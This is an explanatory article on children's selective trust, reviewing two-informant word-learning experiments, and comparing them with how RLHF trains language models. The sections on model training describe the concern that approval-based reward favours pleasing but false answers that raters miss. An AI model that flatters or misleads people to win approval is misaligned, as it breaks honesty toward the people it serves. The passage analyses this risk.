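# Do children trust accurate speakers over approving ones, and do reward-trained models differ?

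## What is selective trust, and why compare it with training by approval?

Selective trust is a learner's tendency to believe or consult one person rather than another because of some difference between them. Developmental psychologists study it mainly in children aged two to six, and mainly with word-learning tasks in which two adults give the same unfamiliar object different names and the child has to choose one. The adults may differ in past accuracy, friendliness, age, or accent. This research began to grow quickly in 2004. In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz (2020) reviewed the word-learning studies and counted 63 papers and 6,525 children.

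The findings also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, and critics worry that this rewards them for pleasing people whether or not they tell the truth. Young children also get a lot of approval from parents and teachers, yet in experiments they often side with the speaker who has been accurate. Whether this answers the critics depends on what approval means and on whether the learner is listening or talking.

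### The credulous child

In philosophy and psychology, testimony is anything a learner hears from someone else rather than observes directly. Children rely on it for much of what they learn. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, mention the shape of the Earth, the existence of germs and the role of the brain in thinking, none of which a child could work out alone. Learning words depends on testimony even more completely. Nothing about a spoon suggests the sound "spoon", so a child can learn that convention only from people who already follow it.

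One old answer is that children cope with this dependence by believing everything. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in a work of 1764 reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, held that God had planted two matching principles in the human mind, one that inclines people to speak the truth and one that inclines them to believe what they hear. He called the second the principle of credulity and thought it "unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood". If belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would grow as they grow, and the wisest old people would be the most credulous. Because the reverse is plainly true, he concluded that credulity comes from nature and that experience limits it. He added that a child with no initial inclination to believe could never learn anything from a teacher.

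Jean Piaget, whose theories shaped the study of children for much of the twentieth century, also thought young children were credulous. According to Sobel and Finiasz, he thought scepticism about other people's claims developed relatively late. On one reading of his argument, young children confuse the physical and mental worlds, and so have trouble separating what someone says from what they should believe. Piaget also held that children learn best through their own activity, which may have done more than his view of credulity to discourage research on testimony. *Anthropologist in the crib*, a review of Paul Harris's book *Trusting What You're Told*, describes that view of learning as foundational in developmental psychology and as having hardened into something like dogma. Outside the field, people still commonly thought of children as gullible. Jarrett (2005), in *You would say that*,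 quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins describing child brains as "gullible, open to almost any suggestion".

### Epistemic vigilance

Few researchers now accept the picture in that form. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) offer the best-known alternative. They claim that humans have cognitive mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means guarding against being misinformed by others.

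Sperber and colleagues begin by conceding a good deal to Reid. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so if honest error were the only danger, even blind reliance on them might be worthwhile. The larger danger is that their interests differ from ours, so they sometimes gain by misleading us. A listener with no defence against this could lose as much from communication as she gained. Because people nevertheless talk to each other constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must adjust their trust well enough to keep communication beneficial on average, and that this ability evolved together with the ability to communicate. They offer this inference as a way of organising research more than as a proof.

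Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust strangers not to collide with them because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

Some experimental evidence, however, suggests that people believe a statement first and need extra effort to reject it. Around 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed adults sentences that supposedly explained Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended later to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to care whether the sentences were true, because nothing follows if a Monishna is not a star. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons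 and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

A listener can check the source of a claim or its content. Checking the source means asking whether the speaker is competent enough to have real information and benevolent enough to intend to share it. Trust in the same person can vary with the topic and the situation. A listener may trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when Joan has one to sell. Checking the content means asking whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues think this takes little effort, since understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener rejects the claim. If Gil, who looks about 22, says he is 29, the listener abandons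 her own guess. The conflict is harder to resolve when she is sure of both her belief and the speaker, because she then has to revise her belief or trust the speaker less.

A three-year-old who hears a pleasant adult call a spoon a duck knows the right word but has no earlier reason to doubt the adult. In experiments, how readily children stop trusting such a speaker varies. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, found that three-year-olds kept believing an adult who repeatedly lied to them about where a sticker was, although children misled by a wrongly placed arrow soon learned to look elsewhere.

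### The two-informant task

Most of the evidence on selective trust comes from the two-informant task, which Koenig, Clément and Harris introduced in *Trust in Testimony* (2004). "Informants" is psychologists' term for the speakers. The version by Pasquini and colleagues is typical.

The child watches short film clips in which a man puts an object on a table between two women in different coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is called. The first objects are a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll, which are all familiar. One woman names all four correctly, and the other calls the spoon a duck and the brush a plate. After every clip the experimenter repeats both names and asks the child which is right, which confirms that the child knows the word and has noticed the disagreement.

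The experimenter then moves on to objects that no preschooler can name, such as a blue and white toilet flapper. The experimenter shows a photograph of it, says that one of the two women can probably help, and asks which one the child would like to ask. This is the ask question, which Koenig and Harris (2005) added to the original design in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Next the child sees the clip, in which one woman calls the flapper a "fep" and the other calls it a "riff", and the experimenter asks what the child thinks it is called. This is the endorse question. The child goes through the sequence with four new objects. At some point the experimenter also asks outright which woman was not very good at answering, which researchers call an explicit judgment.

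The child sees the spoon first and can check what each woman calls it, because she already knows the word. When she later sees the flapper, nothing about it favours "fep" over "riff", so if she still leans towards one woman, she must be relying on something from the earlier clips. To separate accuracy from a preference for a colour, Pasquini and colleagues made the woman in pink the accurate one for half the children and the woman in yellow the accurate one for the other half. They also chose women of similar age and looks, and matched the right and wrong names for the age at which children usually learn them.

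A child who guesses between the two women will pick the accurate one half the time on average. Over four objects, one guesser in sixteen will pick her every time, so a single child's score means little. Researchers instead compare a whole group's average with 50%, and call it selective trust when the average is further above 50% than luck would plausibly explain. A group can pass this test while choosing the accurate woman only 65 or 70% of the time and the inaccurate woman the rest.

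The questions measure somewhat different things. Sobel and Finiasz point out that the endorse question is about what people who speak the child's language would call the object. To answer the ask question, a child has to think about what the two women know. Many researchers use the explicit judgment as a memory check and drop children who fail it, but it may also measure whether the child has come to see a speaker as a bad source in general. It can also influence later answers, because a child who has just told the experimenter that one woman was better may feel bound to go along with her. The set-up is somewhat artificial, since outside a laboratory two people seldom give different names to one object in quick succession.

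Researchers can have the speakers differ in something other than accuracy, or in accuracy and something else. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, list accent and gender among the social characteristics that experimenters have used. It helps to separate what Sobel and Finiasz call epistemic trust, taking in what a person tells you, from interpersonal trust, liking her or feeling close to her. You can dislike a neighbour and still believe what she tells you about bin collection day.

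### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation more probable. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, style and many facts, because facts help with prediction. Most of this text is testimony in the sense above. It includes both careful reference works and confident nonsense, and the procedure makes whatever the writer wrote next more probable, whether or not it is true.

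A pre-trained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully, so developers usually give it examples of good answers and then put it through reward training. Each of the model's outputs gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can score the output by checking whether the result is correct, without anyone's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on people's preferences. Raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. Its predictions serve as scores for far more outputs than any group of people could read. The data record a preference for one answer over the other in the same way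 whether the rater looked up the facts or just liked the tone.

The approval objection applies here because RLHF shapes a model's words according to what people prefer, not what is true. A true answer benefits only when raters recognise it as true and prefer it for that reason, and a pleasing falsehood that nobody catches benefits just as much.

One reply is that children also learn amid social feedback. Adults smile at the right word, correct the wrong one and praise nearly everything, yet preschoolers in the two-informant task tend to prefer the speaker who has been accurate. Evidently a learner can receive a lot of approval without mistaking it for truth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that approval always corrupts learning, but a weaker one to a more careful critic, who will say that the child has handled spoons and so understands the word "spoon" independently of anyone's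 approval. The critic's point is about grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it is about.

### Approval of what, and who is speaking

"Approval" covers at least three situations in this debate. One is approval of the child for her own behaviour, as when a father says "Well done!" after his daughter points at a dog and says "dog". This is the closest counterpart to a reward score.

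Suppose instead that she watches a teacher tell a boy that his drawing is wonderful. To her, the praise is testimony about the drawing, not a reward, and it may be false. If the teacher says the same about every scribble, the girl has reason to discount it.

Approval can also come from a bystander who nods when one woman says "fep" and frowns when the other says "riff". This approval of a speaker's statement is evidence about which name is right. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Fusaro and Harris as a sign that three-year-olds notice such endorsement and doubt, and add that children can benefit from other people's judgments this way. A child who follows the nod may be using the best evidence she has to find the right name. An experiment in which children side with the approved speaker therefore doesn't by itself show that they put approval above truth.

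Friendliness differs from approval, because a speaker can be warm without approving of anything in particular. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, a reliable informant needs both competence and benevolence. A warm manner might be a sign of benevolence, but it gives no information about competence.

The other distinction is between the learner as listener, who must decide whom to believe, and the learner as speaker, who must decide what to say. According to Sperber and colleagues, a listener hopes to get true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener. A falsehood may produce that effect as well as the truth would, though they note that reputation often makes honesty the better policy and that true stories are easier to keep straight. They were writing about people, but their description of the speaker fits RLHF closely. The model is the speaker, the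 rater is the audience, and training selects for a high rating. On this view, much depends on how vigilant the raters are, since a falsehood they catch is not rewarded.

The two-informant task tests children as listeners, whereas the approval objection is about models as speakers. A child who trusts the accurate woman over the inaccurate one might still tell her grandmother that she loves the itchy jumper. The child choosing between "fep" and "riff" should therefore be compared with a model faced with two documents that disagree, and the child who says what will please should be compared with a model trained on ratings.

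## Do children track who has been right?

Children generally track who has been right by age four, and three-year-olds do too under easy conditions. In the 2004 experiments in *Trust in Testimony*, three- and four-year-olds who could identify the reliable or unreliable speaker on two separate tasks then preferred the reliable speaker's new words. Children who couldn't consistently identify the speaker showed no preference.

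A year later, Koenig and Harris found a sharper difference between three- and four-year-olds. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* reports three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, four-year-olds predicted which speaker would be right in future, asked her for new names and accepted the names she gave. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably, but they did choose the accurate speaker when the other one admitted she didn't know.

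Pasquini and colleagues suspected that three-year-olds were losing track of which woman was which. So they had the experimenter refer to each woman by the colour of her shirt, kept both women in the same seats, and raised the number of familiar objects from three to four. Three-year-olds then asked the accurate woman 70% of the time and accepted her answer 67% of the time. Both rates were modest but above chance. The researchers made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

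### What three- and four-year-olds count

Hardly anyone outside a laboratory is always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman made mistakes. They thought a child might trust anyone who has been right at least once, distrust anyone who has been wrong at least once, or keep some kind of count.

Children's choices between women with different records of accuracy can distinguish these strategies. A child who trusts anybody who has ever been right has no reason to prefer a woman who got four names out of four right to one who got only one right. A child who distrusts anybody who has ever been wrong has no reason to prefer a woman who got three out of four right to one who got none right. A child who keeps count can pick the more accurate woman in both pairs.

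The first experiment included 41 children in Buffalo, New York, and the second included 57 in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correct names, out of four | Age 3, ask | Age 3, endorse | Age 4, ask | Age 4, endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 70 | 67 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 against 1 | 65 | 68 | 79 | 80 |
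| 3 against 0 (Buffalo) | 61 | 50 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 against 0 (Cambridge) | 58 | 55 | 72 | 69 |
| 3 against 1 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 62 |

Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had a perfect record. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that children this age trust a speaker until she makes a mistake, and don't distinguish between a speaker who has made one mistake and a speaker who has made four. Consistent with this, when the experimenter asked which woman had not been very good at answering, some of the younger children objected that neither woman had been good.

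With about 20 children per age group, some of these differences are uncertain. The 61% in the third row is close to the 65% in the second, though only the 65% is statistically significant. The evidence for the two-bin account is stronger when all the questions are averaged together, giving 69% and 73% for the pairs with a perfect speaker and 54% for the Buffalo pair without one. Pasquini and colleagues admit that one result doesn't fit. When one woman had given three correct answers and the other had given one, three-year-olds correctly judged which had been better 68% of the time, but then asked and endorsed the women at random, so they may notice differences in accuracy that they don't use when choosing whom to trust.

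Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every pairing. They could have passed the first experiment just by trusting people who were always right and distrusting people who were always wrong. Neither rule helps in the pairing of three against one, where both women were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Four-year-olds still endorsed the more accurate woman 62% of the time, but they asked her only 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If they were counting, they did so roughly, and they needed a gap of about three errors to show a clear preference.

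It remained unclear whether the children were tallying errors or estimating the proportion of wrong answers. Pasquini and colleagues proposed comparing a woman who is right on four of eight objects with a woman who is right on none of four. Both have made four mistakes, so a child who only tallies errors should treat them alike, while a child who estimates proportions should prefer the first.

### A familiar teacher who gets it wrong

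All these speakers were strangers. A child who has spent months with a teacher might stop checking whether she is right, or might trust her so much that a few errors barely matter. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) tested this with 61 children aged three, four and five. Each child watched films of two teachers, one from the child's own preschool or kindergarten class and one from elsewhere. Each teacher was familiar to one group of children and a stranger to another, so a preference for somebody's face or manner could not explain the results.

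Before either teacher made any errors, children favoured their own teacher over an unfamiliar one on 68% of trials at age three, 64% at four and 78% at five. The two teachers then named four familiar objects. For half the children, their own teacher named every object correctly and the unfamiliar teacher named every object incorrectly. For the other half, the roles were reversed. Every child still named the brush correctly, even when their own teacher had just called it a plate.

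When new objects came up, the effect of a teacher's errors differed by age. Three-year-olds whose teacher had been wrong asked her 62% of the time and accepted her word 57% of the time, down from 70% and 66%, a drop that could easily be chance. Four-year-olds whose teacher had been wrong no longer preferred her. They asked her 45% of the time and accepted her word 52% of the time, whereas those whose teacher had been right chose her 93% of the time on both questions. Five-year-olds had asked their teacher on 76% of trials before her errors, but afterwards they asked her on only 20% and accepted her names on 15%.

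Three-year-olds whose own teacher had been wrong judged the two women correctly 67% of the time right after the naming, but only 27% of the time a few minutes later, after the new objects. Among four-year-olds, the figure fell from 75% to 54%. Corriveau and Harris think these children were misremembering the teacher to fit what they already expected of her. Children of all ages were also somewhat more likely to explain their own teacher's errors as pretending and a stranger's as not knowing, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

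The five-year-olds' reversal is the most striking result in this line of work, but it rests on only ten children whose teacher was wrong. They also came from a different town and school than the younger children, so age may not be the only reason the groups responded differently. The errors were also obvious, and a teacher who was wrong about a brush four minutes before the test is easier to doubt than one who is occasionally wrong about history.

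Pasquini and colleagues describe a follow-up by Corriveau and Harris in which three- and four-year-olds saw two strangers, one always right and one always wrong, and chose between them immediately, a day later and a week later. The children's preference for the accurate stranger weakened slightly but was still there after a week.

### One speaker over several encounters

In everyday life, a child usually hears a claim from one person and finds out later whether it was true. In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane recreated this situation in a game with 120 children aged four to seven, most of them visitors to a science museum in Boston.

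The child watches a film in which a woman looks into two cups and says which one holds a sticker. The child picks a cup, and then everyone sees where the sticker was. Over four rounds, the woman is right three times and wrong once, in the first, second or third round. The experimenter tells children beforehand that they can choose the cup the woman names or the other one, so that they don't feel it is rude to disagree.

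Before children had any evidence of the speaker's accuracy, they mostly followed her. If she was wrong in the first round, then in the second they picked the cup she hadn't named more than half the time. After one right and one wrong answer, their choices were at chance. After two right answers and one wrong one, they trusted her about as much as they had at the start, and after two right and none wrong, they trusted her more.

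Pasquini and colleagues left two strategies open, but neither can produce this pattern alone. A child who only counts errors would treat a woman who was wrong in her only round the same as one who was wrong in one round of three. If the child tracked only the proportion of errors, a woman who had been right twice would seem no different from one who hadn't spoken, since neither had made a mistake. Ronfard and Lane favour a single process that uses both right and wrong answers.

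A small formula shows how such a process could work. Suppose a child begins with a mild expectation of honesty and competence, as if she had already seen the woman give one right answer and half of a wrong one. Her estimate that the next answer will be right is then

(right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 1.5).

Before the game, this is 67%. It is 40% after one wrong answer, 57% after one right and one wrong, 67% after two right and one wrong, and 86% after two right. The starting values are illustrative, but the order matches what the children did. The same rule can produce both initial trust and quick loss of trust, because a single observation counts for a lot when there are few others.

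By the last round, every child had seen the woman be right twice and wrong once, and whether the error was early or recent made no robust difference to their trust. Half the children heard her apologise ("I'm really sorry. I made a mistake"). They were more likely to think the error was accidental, but they trusted her next claim no more than the other children did. Ratings of how nice and smart she was dipped after the error and then recovered, but again this did not account for the changes in trust.

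These children were older than the three-year-olds in Jaswal and colleagues' study, who kept believing an adult who lied about the sticker. Ronfard and Lane note other work in which three- and four-year-olds followed a single inaccurate speaker for several rounds in a row. Hearing a second speaker give the right answer may help young children doubt the first, and by school age they seem able to doubt an inaccurate speaker without that help.

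### When there is no record to go on

Children can track a speaker's accuracy only if they already know some of the answers. A child can check what a speaker says about spoons, but not about the inside of the heart. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro proposed in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (August 2026) that children fill this gap by looking at how much a speaker tells them.

Informativeness here means how far a statement narrows down the possibilities, and it can conflict with accuracy. "A dibleur is a dibleur" is certainly true but rules nothing out. "A dibleur is a bird" could be false, and "a dibleur is a bird with a very long yellow beak" could be false in more ways, because anything that refutes the shorter claim also refutes the longer one. A child who cared only about avoiding falsehood should therefore pick the speaker who repeats the word.

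In the first of two preregistered studies, 225 children in and around Paris, aged roughly four to eleven, watched a rabbit and a cow explain invented words. In the main condition, one animal always said something true but empty, such as that a dibleur is a dibleur, and the other gave informative answers that the child could not check. Children preferred the informative animal when choosing whom to ask and what to believe. Of the 114 who judged which animal was best at explaining things, 98 chose the informative one.

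Children's preference for "bird" over "dibleur" as an explanation is not very surprising, since a true but uninformative answer hardly addresses the question. The later phase is better evidence because both animals then gave equally specific names for unfamiliar objects, and children still leaned towards the one that had been informative before. This preference appeared on some measures at age four and on all of them by five.

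Bernard and colleagues tested the other 110 children with familiar words. One animal said that a shoe is a shoe, and the other made false claims, such as that a bird is a shoe. The children's preference reversed, and they turned to the animal whose statements were true but uninformative. So they accept the risk of error when they can't check a claim, but not once they notice that the speaker is wrong.

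The second study, with 159 children aged four to ten, examined why. Children heard pairs of speakers and said which knew more about the new word. They chose the speaker who gave more information, even when both added details but one speaker's were redundant, such as "birds with eyes and a beak" compared with "birds with a very long yellow beak". This makes it unlikely that children were just favoring longer sentences. That comparison was harder, though, and children chose the more informative speaker above chance only from nearly age five. Bernard and colleagues call the inference a quantity-competence presumption: other things being equal, someone who tells you more probably knows more.

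This is a reasonable first guess about strangers, but it is easy to exploit. A speaker can invent a yellow beak without being caught if nobody is going to look at the bird. The children got no feedback in the second study, so it can't show how quickly they would drop the presumption if the details turned out to be made up.

### How large and how robust is the effect?

The largest pooled estimate comes from Sobel and Finiasz, who combined 666 results from 105 studies in 63 papers. Each result covered a particular age group, condition and question. When speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, children chose the better one 67% of the time, both when deciding whom to ask and when deciding whose answer to endorse. When asked directly which speaker was good or bad at naming things, they were right 78% of the time.

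Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, reviewed experiments on speakers' past accuracy and reported the results as d, the average difference divided by the typical spread between individuals. For three-year-olds, the median d was 0.60 when children chose which speaker to ask and 0.61 when they chose whose answer to accept. For four-year-olds, the medians were 0.80 and 0.96.

If d measures the distance from guessing, we can convert it into a percentage of choices. Children's scores in these tasks often have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, as the three-year-olds' did on the simplest ask question in the study by Pasquini and colleagues. A d of 0.6 then puts the average score about 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing, or 66%. A d of 0.80 means about 72%, and 0.96 about 76%, or roughly three objects out of four. By the same calculation, the four-year-olds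 in Buffalo had a d of nearly 2 when one woman was always right and the other always wrong. This much-cited result is well above what similar experiments usually find.

The two reviews agree on the rough size of the effect but not on how it changes with age. Sobel and Finiasz found that children get better with age at choosing whom to ask and at judging the speakers, while their scores on the endorse question hardly change between about two and six. Tong and colleagues found that the endorse effect grows from three to four. This may be partly because Sobel and Finiasz included toddlers and single-speaker experiments, and pooled accuracy with other differences between speakers. Research on toddlers is also divided. Some experiments find that two-year-olds learn words selectively, but in another, by Krogh-Jespersen and Echols, they learned equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant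 speakers.

Several checks suggest that the basic effect is real. If small studies were published only when they happened to get strong results, smaller samples should show higher scores, but Sobel and Finiasz found no such relation. Scores also didn't depend on the year of publication or on whether children saw puppets, photographs, films or live adults, although few experiments used live adults for the ask question. Sobel and Finiasz found no sign that asking children to judge the speakers outright changes their other answers. But children who had been asked whom they would like to consult were more likely to endorse the better speaker afterwards, so some of the 67% may reflect a wish to be consistent.

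Pasquini and colleagues ran their test twice, showing the same film of a mostly right woman and an always wrong woman to children in Buffalo and then in Cambridge. Four-year-olds passed both times, though with lower scores in Cambridge, and three-year-olds failed both times. The Paris study, in which children rejected the animal that made false claims about shoes, amounts to a preregistered test of the earlier finding in another language, with cartoon-like characters instead of adults.

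There is less evidence on how widely the effect holds. The children in the experiments described here lived in New York State, Massachusetts and the Paris region, and many came from middle-class families. Tong and colleagues cite Chinese studies alongside Western ones, and the papers that Sobel and Finiasz pooled include a 2013 comparison of three cultures by Lucas, Lewis and colleagues. But Sobel and Finiasz did not code where children lived, so their average can't show whether children elsewhere weigh accuracy as heavily.

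Averages also don't show how individual children behave. A group score of 67% could mean that every child chose the accurate speaker about two-thirds of the time, or that a third of them always chose her and the rest guessed. The 2004 experiments suggest something closer to the second pattern, since the children who could consistently tell the speakers apart were selective and the others were not. If that holds generally, three-year-olds who side with the accurate speaker may differ from those who don't mainly in having kept track of who said what.

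## Do children notice whether a speaker could see or know?

By about age four, children usually consider whether a speaker was in a position to know. They are more willing to believe someone who has looked at a hidden toy than someone who hasn't, and in some games they forgive mistakes that a speaker made because she couldn't see. In the standard naming task, though, even six- and seven-year-olds don't forgive such mistakes. Four- and five-year-olds also tend to follow a majority whether or not its members all rely on the same observation.

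A child could prefer an accurate speaker just by counting right and wrong answers, without any idea of what knowledge is. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Identifying unreliable informants*, compare such a child to someone listening to two speaking clocks, who can learn to distrust the one that is always wrong without knowing how either works. But counting answers penalises a speaker who was wrong only because she couldn't see, and credits a speaker who was right only because somebody told her the answers. A child who considers how the speaker found out can correct for both errors. How the speaker found out is also a sign of accuracy that doesn't depend on how nice the speaker is, although Lane and colleagues reported in 2013 that niceness can outweigh it for young children.

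### Looking and touching

Perceptual access means having seen, heard or touched the thing one is talking about. In 1999, Robinson, Champion and Mitchell tested how young children weigh their own view about a hidden object against that of an adult who has or hasn't seen it. In *Gaining knowledge via other minds* (2011), Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo sum up that study and several later ones, reporting that three- and four-year-olds were more likely to believe the adult when she was well informed.

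Some of the later experiments used a toy tunnel with a window in its side and a curtain at one end. The child first examined two toys that differed only in colour, such as a red cat and a blue cat, or only in hardness. The experimenter secretly put one of them in the tunnel, and each player then either looked through the window or reached in past the curtain. Looking revealed only the colour, and touching revealed only the hardness. Children believed the adult about the colour if she had looked and disregarded her if she had only touched the toy. When the question was about hardness, they did the opposite. A simple rule such as "trust whoever looked" would have failed on half of these questions.

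Young children don't always believe a speaker, even one who has looked at what she is describing. Robinson, Mitchell and Nye's *Young children's treating of utterances as unreliable sources of knowledge* reports two investigations, with 62 and 59 children aged three and four. An adult looked into a box whose outside suggested the wrong contents, then told the child what was really there. Some children didn't believe her, even though they had watched her look and could remember what she had said. They treated hearing about the contents as less reliable than seeing them.

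Younger preschoolers also have trouble rejecting a speaker's false claim to know something. In *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims*, speakers said things like "I know where it is". Both younger and older preschoolers accepted the claim from a speaker who had been able to see what happened, but only the older children reliably rejected it from a speaker who hadn't. Many of the younger ones did reject it and gave a valid reason, which suggests that the ability to reject such claims develops gradually between about three and four.

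### Which mistakes do children excuse?

A speaker who makes mistakes for lack of information may be right once better informed. To test whether children allow for this, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, had 67 children play the tunnel game with a monkey puppet. The puppet began by misidentifying three toys in a row. For some children, it lacked the information it needed. For example, it had only felt a toy before guessing its colour. For the others, it had looked at the toy and still named the wrong colour.

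In the test, each child guessed first, and then the puppet, now properly informed in both groups, contradicted her. Of the 35 children who had seen it make excusable errors, 25 accepted its answer both times. Of the 32 who had seen it make inexplicable errors, 11 accepted its answer both times, 10 once and 11 never, roughly as expected if they had ignored the puppet and guessed. Nursery and school children did about equally well. The youngest child was three years and nine months old, so the experiment can't show whether children who have just turned three would also excuse the puppet.

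Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009), in *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, made it harder to believe a speaker who had been wrong, because children had to give up their own expectation to do so. The 97 children were aged between three years eight months and five years nine months. Each child found a toy cat in a building-block box, in a cereal box and in a DVD case. A puppet called Dexter then said what he thought was in each one. In the first group, he saw only the outsides and guessed blocks, cereal and a DVD. In the second, he looked inside but still said horse, frog and cow. Finally, for both groups, he looked into a crayon box and contradicted whatever the child expected to find there. In the first group, 57% of the children believed him, compared with 20% in the second.

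Part of this gap may arise because crayons are a more believable thing to find in a crayon box than fish. Most children expected another cat, and they heard "crayons" from the Dexter with an excuse but "fish" from the Dexter without one. The 35 children who expected crayons allow a fairer comparison, because they all heard "fish". Of these, 17 out of 24 believed the Dexter with an excuse, and 3 out of 11 believed the one without. The difference is still large, though the numbers are small. Among all the children who had seen excusable errors, 75% of those who could explain the errors (one said that the box had "cornflakes on the front") believed Dexter, compared with 41% of those who could not.

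Children did not make the same allowance in the two-informant task. In the first experiment in *Identifying unreliable informants*, 123 children aged three to five watched films in which one speaker named a cup, a book and a shoe correctly and the other got them all wrong. For some children, the inaccurate speaker wore a scarf as a blindfold while naming them. The experimenter said that this speaker couldn't see, and later pointed out that the scarf had come off. Both speakers then named new objects that they could both see.

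Four- to five-year-olds accepted the accurate speaker's new names 77% of the time when the other speaker had no excuse, and 67% of the time when the other speaker had worn the blindfold. For three- to four-year-olds, the figures were 66% and 55%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with 24 to 32 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even children who excused the blindfolded speaker's mistakes might prefer the accurate speaker, because they still wouldn't know how reliable the blindfolded speaker's vocabulary was.

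The second experiment is more informative because neither speaker had been right. In it, 148 children aged three to seven saw one speaker make mistakes while blindfolded and the other make mistakes while able to see. A child who excuses the blindfolded speaker should prefer that speaker's names. Children aged three to five chose those names 50% of the time, and six- and seven-year-olds chose them 53% of the time. Yet when asked why the blindfolded speaker had been wrong, 82% of the oldest group said the speaker couldn't see. In a third experiment, 28 children of about five still showed no preference after first hearing both speakers say correctly that a book is for reading, which gave them some evidence that the blindfolded speaker was normally competent.

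Nurmsoo and Robinson consider several explanations. Children might explain past errors and predict future ones by separate mental processes that they don't connect. This is plausible for three-year-olds with limited capacity to process information, but less so for seven-year-olds, and it doesn't easily explain the tunnel game. Or the films may be too strange. An adult calls a cup a dog and nobody on screen reacts, so children may treat the speakers more like machines than people. Or children may be especially cautious about learning words, because a wrong word will mislead them repeatedly, whereas a mistake about which toy is in a tunnel matters only once.

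Some independent evidence supports a difference between lasting and one-off facts. In *Variations in children's use of individuals' past accuracy* (2012), Brosseau-Liard tested children aged four to seven on general facts about a category of things and on facts about one particular thing. The children used a speaker's past accuracy to decide whether to learn general facts from her, but disregarded it for particular ones. In two further experiments, four- and five-year-olds used a speaker's access to information to predict whether she would know a particular fact. This division is sensible because someone who knows the names of tools will probably know the name of another tool, but that knowledge doesn't help her guess what is in a closed box.

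Preschoolers can also give more weight to what a speaker knows now than to the speaker's past accuracy. In a 2008 dissertation, *Preschool children's interpretation of others' history of accuracy*, Brosseau-Liard found that four- and five-year-olds revised their preference for the previously accurate speaker when they had evidence of what each speaker currently knew. Brosseau-Liard and Birch (2011) likewise found that children can regain trust in a speaker who was wrong before but now has the right information.

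Caution about words doesn't fully justify what children did in the blindfold experiments. Calling a cup a dog is evidence of a poor vocabulary only if the speaker can see the cup, so a child who treats blindfolded and seeing speakers alike is ignoring useful evidence. The tunnel game and the films also differ in more than the kind of fact involved. The game has a single puppet that takes turns with the child, while the films show two rival adults. Any of these differences might help children connect an error with its cause.

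### Right answers with help

A speaker can also be right without knowing much. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (2011), Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson tested whether children notice this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough*, the child in their first study showed two puppets pictures of familiar animals, such as an elephant and a cow. Both puppets named every animal correctly, but one always got the answer from a teddy bear. The experimenter then took the bear away, produced a picture of a mongoose and asked which puppet could say what it was.

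Both puppets gave the same number of right answers, but only one had answered unaided. Three-year-olds chose the two puppets about equally often, while four- and five-year-olds tended to choose the unaided one. In a second study, four-year-olds also trusted what the unaided puppet told them more. By age four, then, children must be using something besides the number of right answers.

But asking for help is a visible sign of ignorance, and children might have learned to avoid anyone who does it. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) removed this clue in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*. They told 64 four- and five-year-olds that one of two puppets had secretly peeked under three cups. When the experimenter asked what was under a cup, one puppet said "There's a hippo under this cup" and then lifted it. The other lifted the cup, looked, and then said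 the same thing. Both puppets were accurate and both looked, so only the order of their actions differed.

When asked which puppet had peeked earlier, 69% of the children picked the one that had spoken before looking, and 75% picked the same puppet when asked which one knew what was under the last cup. In a later experiment, the puppets disagreed about what was under the last cup. Children used the same clue, whether a puppet had spoken before looking, to decide which one to believe, without first having to say which puppet knew.

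### When a majority shares one piece of evidence

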